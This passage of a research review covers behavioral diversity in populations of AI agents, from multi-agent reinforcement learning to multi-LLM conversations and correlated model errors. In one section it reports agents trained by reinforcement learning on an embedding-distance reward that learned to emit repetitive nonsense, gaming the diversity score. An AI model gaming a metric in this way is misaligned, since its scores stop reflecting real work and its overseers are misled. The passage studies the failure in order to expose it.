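Teiletche and colleagues trained learners with PopGen partners and tested them with four hand-written programs in each of four games. The table shows the average reward with whichever test partner a learner did worst with, and the standard deviation over five runs:

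| Game | PopGen partners | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 (CoMeDi) |
| Foraging | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 (FCP) |
| Predator and prey | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 (FCP) |
| Overcooked | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 (CoMeDi) |

PopGen had the highest worst-case reward in every game, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in predator-prey. Its learners also had the highest average reward with 14 of the 16 test partners. The other two were Overcooked partners that served soup but never carried onions. CoMeDi's learners averaged 141 and 112 with them, while PopGen's averaged 53 with both.

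The training partners compared in Overcooked also differed in skill. The self-play pairs spent most of their time moving onions and almost never served a soup, so a learner that trained with them had partners that were unskilled as well as similar. The test partners were hand-written programs, which may resemble PopGen's programs more than they resemble people.

Another experiment controls for more of these factors. Teiletche and colleagues gave every Overcooked learner the same amount of training and a pool of eight partners, but varied how many of the eight were distinct, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct partners, learners earned almost nothing with their worst test partner in every run. With three or more, this reward averaged as much as 39. Average reward over all test partners rose by 34% when they added a fourth distinct partner, then leveled off. The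 diversity score rose from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four, then also leveled off.

This result is good evidence that more varied partners can cause better cooperation. But each new partner also raises the chance that the pool contains one that plays like a test partner, which is how Teiletche and colleagues explain the result. The diversity score may simply rise with that chance.

They also compared two pools with identical diversity scores. Both used the same descriptions, but the agents in one pool were programs and those in the other were trained on reward functions that a language model had written. Learners that practiced with the programs did better with new partners in all four games. The programs followed their descriptions in 66% of recordings on average, compared with 43% for the agents trained on reward functions. A score based on descriptions can therefore be high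 even when the agents don't behave as described.

### Why the partner studies disagree

The diversity scores in these studies measure different things. A pool can have varied actions but similar subtask counts, or varied descriptions that its agents don't follow. So even if we know how one score relates to performance, we can't infer much about the others.

A pool may help mainly by including partners that require the same responses as the strangers a learner will meet. Suppose each stranger requires one of four equally common responses. A pool that teaches two of them prepares the learner for half the strangers, and moving its partners further apart helps only if it forces the learner to find a new response. This would explain many of the results, including why PopGen's gains leveled off after about four partners and why wide variation in subtask counts could fail to help. None of the studies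 tests this explanation directly.

Differences in skill complicate the comparison further. Pools that include partly trained agents prepare a learner for weak partners, which matters if the test partners are weak. The quality-diversity population had by far the lowest skill variance of the five, so its generalist may have failed for lack of practice with partners of different abilities. To test whether a diversity score matters in itself, researchers would need to vary the score while holding constant the partners' skill, the size of the pool and the best responses it requires. If performance didn't change, the extra diversity would be superficial for that test.

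### When a team can gain from diversity

For teams, there is a theory of when diversity can increase reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, consider agents that each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule, $T_j$, turns the agents' efforts on task $j$ into a score for that task. Another rule, $U$, combines the scores for all $M$ tasks into the team's reward:

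$$R(A) = U\big(T_1(a_1),\dots,T_M(a_M)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the full plan, and $a_j$ lists each agent's effort on task $j$. In a uniform team, every agent divides its effort in the same way. The *heterogeneity gain* is the best reward any team can earn minus the best reward a uniform team can earn:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}$$

Suppose two robots have work to do in two rooms, and the team's reward is the lower of the two rooms' scores. Whether they should specialize depends on how their efforts in a room combine:

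| A room's score is | Example | Both robots split their time equally | One robot works in each room | Heterogeneity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger effort | Searching, where one thorough search is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The average effort | Sweeping, where all work adds up | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The smaller effort | Lifting furniture, which takes two | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

When the robots search, dividing the rooms doubles the reward. When they sweep, the two scores add up to at most 1 under any plan, so the lower one can't exceed 1/2. Specialists would differ as much as possible in where they work but earn the same as a uniform team. When they lift furniture, specializing loses the whole reward.

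Amir and colleagues prove more generally that the heterogeneity gain is zero if no task's score falls when agents share the same total effort more evenly. Any plan can be made uniform by giving every agent the team's average division of effort. The total effort on each task stays the same but is evenly shared, so no task's score falls. If uneven effort strictly raises a task's score, and a higher score on any task raises the reward, the gain is positive unless the best uniform plans put everyone on a single task.

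The gain from specialization also depends on what the agents can do. If each robot must spend all its time in one room, a uniform team leaves the other room unswept and earns 0. Two robots in separate rooms still earn 1/2, so specialization now helps with sweeping, even though the reward rule hasn't changed.

In experiments with four agents and four tasks, teams trained by reinforcement learning reached the gains the theory predicted. The theory also predicted which rewards would favor diversity in longer games of navigation and tag. But the trained teams didn't always find the best plan, and the measured heterogeneity gain in navigation was sometimes negative. The gain disappeared when agents with a shared policy could observe more of each other, because they could then take on different jobs under the same policy. So a positive heterogeneity gain shows that different behavior can help,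 but not that agents need separate policies or that a higher diversity score is always better.

### Setting a soccer team's diversity

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives stronger evidence on whether diversity causes better outcomes, because it sets each team's System Neural Diversity (SND) directly. In its experiments, physically identical soccer players trained against scripted opponents, with three runs per setting. Two-player teams that could dribble but not kick did best at an SND of 0.2 and worse at 0.1 and 0.5. When players could also kick, the best target was 0.75.

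The same pattern appeared in teams of five. Without kicking, teams at a suitable SND averaged about 1, meaning they scored in nearly every match, while uniform teams averaged 0.75. With kicking, teams with no limit on diversity became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game. A higher diversity score therefore predicted better results only up to a level that depended on what the players could do.

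In the recordings, uniform players often all chased the ball, while more diverse teams learned to pass, which helps explain the benefit. In five-player teams, one player stayed near its own goal and blocked attacks, and the pairwise distances showed that it behaved differently from the other four. This division of labor resembles the search example, since one good goalkeeper is enough but the team also needs someone to attack.

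The best diverse five-player team then played 10,000 matches against the best uniform one. Both had scored in almost every match against the scripted opponents. The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches and had the ball more often. The uniform team didn't necessarily win the rest, because matches could end without a goal. Playing so many matches makes the result precise only for these two trained teams, and training new teams might produce a larger or smaller difference.

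The paper also reports that diverse agents were better at finding cooperative solutions when rewards were sparse. If a reward arrives only when several agents do different things at once, agents that all try the same action are unlikely to find it. Diversity helps with exploration in this case, and the finished team may need less of it than it had during training.

### Equal reward but different resilience

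In Bettini and colleagues' off-center load task, SND predicted how well teams withstood noise, which the training reward did not. The team with separate policies had a higher SND and withstood noise better than the team with a shared policy, although both earned the same reward.

One likely reason is that separate policies can learn fixed roles, while a shared policy has to infer them from noisy observations. If so, reliable roles helped, and a larger distance between the policies might add nothing. One could test this by setting several teams with separate policies to different SND values and adding the same noise. Statistical tests confirmed the difference between the two teams, but they compared episodes from already trained policies, so they don't show how much the result would vary with new training runs.

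Another task tested whether a team could keep a useful skill while it wasn't needed. Two robots had to travel north at a set speed while staying a meter apart. At times, a wind blew against them. One robot had a shape that could shelter the other from the wind if it traveled in front, but neither robot could observe which shape it had. Bettini and colleagues trained teams in four phases, with 11 runs:

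1. **No wind:** teams with shared and separate policies earned the same reward, and SND stayed below 0.5 in the teams with separate policies.
2. **Wind:** the robots with separate policies learned to shelter from it. Their reward and SND rose, while the robots with a shared policy couldn't learn the formation.
3. **No wind:** both kinds of team earned the same reward again, but the robots with separate policies kept the sheltering formation, and SND reflected this.
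4. **Wind:** the robots with separate policies immediately reached the maximum reward.

In the third phase, SND differed between teams that were prepared for wind and teams that weren't, even though their rewards were equal. But a higher score didn't always mean better preparation. When the wind returned, the robots did at least as well as before with a lower SND, because they had learned to act alike wherever their roles didn't require a difference. The score also didn't identify the skill the team had kept, which depended on which robot traveled in front.

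Bettini and colleagues caution that too much specialization can make a team fragile, because highly specialized agents can't take over from one another. Suppose a task has two essential roles. Four agents that are all a distance of 1 apart have an SND of 1, but if only one agent can fill each role, the team fails when it loses either of those two. If two identical agents fill each role instead, SND falls to 0.67, and the team can lose any one agent and still do the task.

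## Diversity in populations of language-model agents

Agents built on language models act by writing text, and they rarely write the same sentence even when they mean the same thing. For example, "Meet me at the café" and "See you in the coffee shop" share only one word but call for the same response, while adding "don't" to the first sentence reverses the response it calls for. A metric that treats every new sentence as a new action would almost always be near its maximum, so researchers compare the agents' words, the meanings of their sentences or the correctness of their answers.

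### Words, embeddings and the Vendi Score

The simplest lexical measure counts how many different words the agents use. Another, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number. "Add salt to soup" and "add salt to rice" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so their distinct-2 score is 0.67. Both measures depend on the amount of text and can rise when an agent rephrases itself.

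To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual distance between embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine distance,

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The Vendi Score, which gives the effective number of different behaviors in an archive, does the same for a set of texts. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation, which *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) sets out, starts from a matrix $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical texts. Dividing $K$ by the number of texts $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

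$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log\lambda_i\Big)$$

For two texts with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$:

| Similarity of the two texts | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 (wholly dissimilar) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |

The score depends partly on the similarity the embedding model assigns to texts on the same subject, so it is not simply a count of ideas. If 50 texts all differ and every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is only 5.8. With 100 such texts it is 7.2, so scores are comparable only for sets of the same size.

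### Three agents talking for 1,000 rounds

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied what happens when language models talk only to each other. Three copies of one model received a prompt placing them in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". They had no topic, task or reward. In each round they spoke in random order and reacted to one another's messages, with access to the recent conversation and older messages retrieved by a memory system. The models' weights stayed fixed, so only the text they read changed between rounds.

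Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds. Kong and colleagues split the text into blocks of ten rounds and embedded each block. *Within-run diversity* is the distance between a block and the first block of the same run. *Cross-run diversity* is the average distance between blocks from the same point in different runs.

In the last 200 rounds, the agents were still introducing 0.70 new words per 100, about twice the rate expected from drawing words at random with the same overall frequencies. But their conversations stayed close to where they had begun. The last 500 rounds were at an average distance of 0.19 from the first ten, and this distance showed no clear upward trend in the second half of the runs.

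A conversation can stay a short distance from its start and still cover a growing range of subjects. To test for narrowing, Kong and colleagues therefore compared Vendi Scores for equal amounts of text from the first and last thirds of each run. The score divided by the number of texts fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.696. A topic model, which identifies words that tend to occur together and uses no embeddings, gives stronger evidence of narrowing. The effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

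The different models did not all converge on similar text. A classifier trained on shorter runs still assigned the model that wrote the text an average probability between 0.72 and 0.99, compared with 0.20 by chance.

To compare agents with humans, Kong and colleagues took six discussion questions from Reddit and had groups of three agents discuss them. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and the models came from four families. They compared 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each discussion. The human threads moved further from their opening text than the agent discussions did, with an average distance of 0.51 against 0.37, and had higher normalized Vendi Scores, at 0.56 against 0.25. The human threads also had more contributors, and a statistical adjustment for this reduced the difference in distance from 0.14 to 0.13 and the difference in Vendi Score from 0.31 to 0.23.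 The adjustment is rough because there were only six questions and the comparison was between three copies of one model and many different people.

### Thirteen attempts to restore diversity

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the temperature, the length of messages, the prompts and personas, the memory system and the number of agents. They also tried other simulation frameworks and models with fewer safety restrictions. The table shows estimated effects for five of the more elaborate interventions:

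| Intervention | Change in within-run diversity | Change in cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models instead of three copies | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Reducing the model's tendency to agree with others | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Penalizing words that resemble recent messages | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Adding unrelated text every 30 rounds | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | +0.40 | +0.26 |

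Apart from reinforcement learning, no intervention significantly increased either kind of diversity. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiments could have missed moderate improvements. For example, moving Phi-4 to the AutoGen framework raised its within-run diversity by 0.20, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

Changing the temperature produced the widest gap between diversity of vocabulary and diversity of meaning. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36 but reduced its within-run diversity from 0.15 to 0.02 and its cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02. The agents were producing fragments of code and of several languages. Long stretches of such fragments may have similar embeddings because the randomness averages out, just as it does when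 agents acting at random have the same action probabilities. Kong and colleagues caution that higher temperatures don't reduce diversity in general. Conversations usually moved furthest from their start at intermediate temperatures.

Reinforcement learning, which did change the weights, failed in another way. At each turn, the small model Qwen-7B wrote six candidate replies, and training favored those with embeddings far from the recent conversation and from the start of the run. The distance between runs rose because each run repeated different nonsense. One run filled its messages with variations on "next step" in English and Chinese. Most of the movement within runs also came at the beginning. The gain in within-run diversity shrank from 0.40 to 0.09 and was no longer significant when measured from the second block instead of the first.

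Embedding distance can therefore be gamed, like the distances between actions and states. To check that it tracks meaning, Kong and colleagues had two other language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of excerpts, and the ratings fell as distance rose (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.72). But the excerpts all came from ordinary runs, so the check doesn't cover the kind of text that training on the metric produced. The word count exposed the problem, because the trained agents' vocabulary soon stopped growing. At temperature 2, the word count was misleading, but embedding distance was not. Using both measures would have flagged both failures, although the explanations came from reading the transcripts.

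### Possible causes, and agents outside the laboratory

Interaction may not be necessary for this effect. A single agent that read only its own earlier messages also moved away from its starting point and then leveled off. Kong and colleagues suspect that models reinforce whatever already dominates the conversation. In a Llama model, they found components that make a word more likely to be followed by whatever followed it earlier. They also report that words that were rare early on tended to disappear, while common ones survived. This is weaker evidence, because rare words would often fail to reappear even without any narrowing.

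The agents had no task, so a swap test would have had no outcomes or best responses to compare. The experiment shows that their conversations covered a limited range, but not that the agents had lost a difference that would matter for some purpose.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, checked for the same narrowing on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people configure and steer. For 30,076 regularly active agents, they measured the average distance among an agent's own posts and comments in a week and, separately, the distance from each post or comment to the five most similar ones by other agents. Over the weeks, agents became less varied individually and slightly more similar to one another.

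The measures are separate, much as average action entropy is separate from the divergence between agents, because an agent can write about many subjects that all the others also cover, or keep repeating something that no other agent says. Interviews with 11 users and a survey of 53 suggest that people whose agents stayed varied gave them broader material and changed it when the output became repetitive. The study is observational, so it can't show that these efforts caused the variety. Lai and colleagues also note that embedding distance depends on topic, genre, length and a model's characteristic phrasing, as well as new ideas.

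### How discussion structure affects ideas

Diversity has a clearer purpose when agents work toward a product. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), small groups of agents discussed a machine learning topic and wrote a research proposal. Each setup included 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. The Vendi Score compares the finished proposals, so it measures diversity between groups, not among the members of one group. Five doctoral students judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, and the Vendi Score matched the majority in 87% of cases.

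The table compares five kinds of group. Phrase diversity is a version of distinct-3 that gives more weight to unusual phrases, and another language model scored the quality:

| Group | Vendi Score, all topics together | Average Vendi Score within a topic | Phrase diversity | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 2.75 | 0.79 | 7.88 |
| A senior leader with junior collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 0.78 | 8.03 |
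| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 0.78 | 8.32 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 1.66 | 0.64 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 8.50 |

Groups with different expert roles produced the least diverse proposals overall, although they repeated phrases less than groups without roles. Chen and colleagues conclude that authority makes agents converge. Their transcripts partly support this, since collaborators in leader-led groups often opened by agreeing and almost never objected, but these groups had the second-highest diversity score across all topics. When Chen and colleagues removed the hierarchy and varied only the personas and the tone of the prompts, senior researchers scored slightly higher than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89 within topics).

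Chen and colleagues also recommend having agents write down ideas independently before they discuss them. Agents that did this began their discussions with ideas that were further apart, but their finished proposals were no more diverse. In a controlled test with senior personas, writing independently first lowered the average Vendi Score within a topic from 3.13 with open discussion to 2.67, and the score was lower for all 20 topics. With junior personas, the scores were 2.24 with open discussion and 2.20 with independent writing first, which is not a significant difference.

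This may be because the first message in an open discussion varies by chance and sets the direction, while three independent drafts usually include the ideas the model produces most often. If so, drafting independently can make the members of each group more different while making the groups more alike. The junior groups also scored well below the senior ones in this test, the opposite of what one would expect from the table, so the effect of a persona seems to depend heavily on the format of the discussion.

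Larger groups produced slightly more diverse proposals, with the average score within a topic rising from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven. Chen and colleagues define efficiency as the score divided by the number of agents and report that it fell from 1.03 to 0.47. But each discussion produces one proposal regardless of group size, so there was little reason to expect the diversity of 50 proposals to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

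Mixing models made a larger difference. When DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each played one of the doctoral students, the Vendi Score within topics rose from 2.75 to 3.40, and it increased in 19 of 20 topics. A smaller test found a slight decrease for the same kind of group, but it compared 25 mixed-model proposals per topic with 50 from a single model, and smaller samples tend to have lower Vendi Scores. Kong and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models, but they measured long conversations without a task rather than finished work.

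### Models that make the same mistakes

Questions with known answers allow a more functional comparison. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. A higher figure means they tend to fail together, which makes one a poor check on the other. But this comparison doesn't measure whether they give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models agree when both are wrong:

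$$A_{ij} = P\big(y_i = y_j \;\big|\; y_i \neq y^*,\ y_j \neq y^*\big)$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the models' answers and $y^*$ is the correct one. Restricting the comparison to shared errors prevents accurate models from looking alike merely because they are both right. On a question with $k$ options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree with probability $1/(k-1)$. The results on two public leaderboards were well above this:

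| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The measure can reveal near-duplicate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

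More accurate models made more similar errors. On Helm, a pair's agreement was about 0.02 higher if both models came from the same company, and about 0.14 higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a separate metric that adjusts for accuracy and uses the models' answer probabilities. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so models can agree more often than chance without having a common origin.

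*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the answers. Its actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions, so on about half of them, more than 60% of the models gave the same wrong answer.

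Errors that language models share can affect evaluations and hiring. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts mistakes it would make itself. They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, and if they had all used the same model, it would have been 75%. Some of the agreement between firms may be justified, since every firm should rank a poorly qualified applicant low.

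Later work extends the question to groups of models that vote. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites the paper *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. A standard formula shows how correlated errors can reduce nine votes to two effective ones. If the errors of every pair of $n$ judges have correlation $\rho$, their average score is only as precise as that of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. When $\rho$ is about 0.44, the average of nine judges is as precise as that of two independent ones.

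### From single answers to long tasks

Agreement on test questions compares agents one answer at a time, so it doesn't capture how an agent's mistakes change what it encounters next. Suppose two coding agents misread a specification in the same way. One runs a test, notices the problem and starts again, while the other builds on the mistake for hours and fails. Two agents that agree on nearly every question might also differ in one early decision, such as which library to use, and produce programs that can't work together.

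Test questions also leave out the influence of other agents. Two models may make different mistakes when they answer separately but not after they read each other's messages. In Chen and colleagues' leader-led groups, for example, collaborators tended to adopt the leader's framing. An agent also may not act on what it writes, which was a problem with PopGen's partner descriptions too.

A more direct test would give agents the same long tasks and record which tasks each agent completes, both alone and after taking over from another agent partway through. If a second agent usually completes tasks the first has failed, the two differ in a way that matters for that work, even if they write similar sentences. Adding an agent that fails on the same tasks as the first provides little protection, however different its wording.
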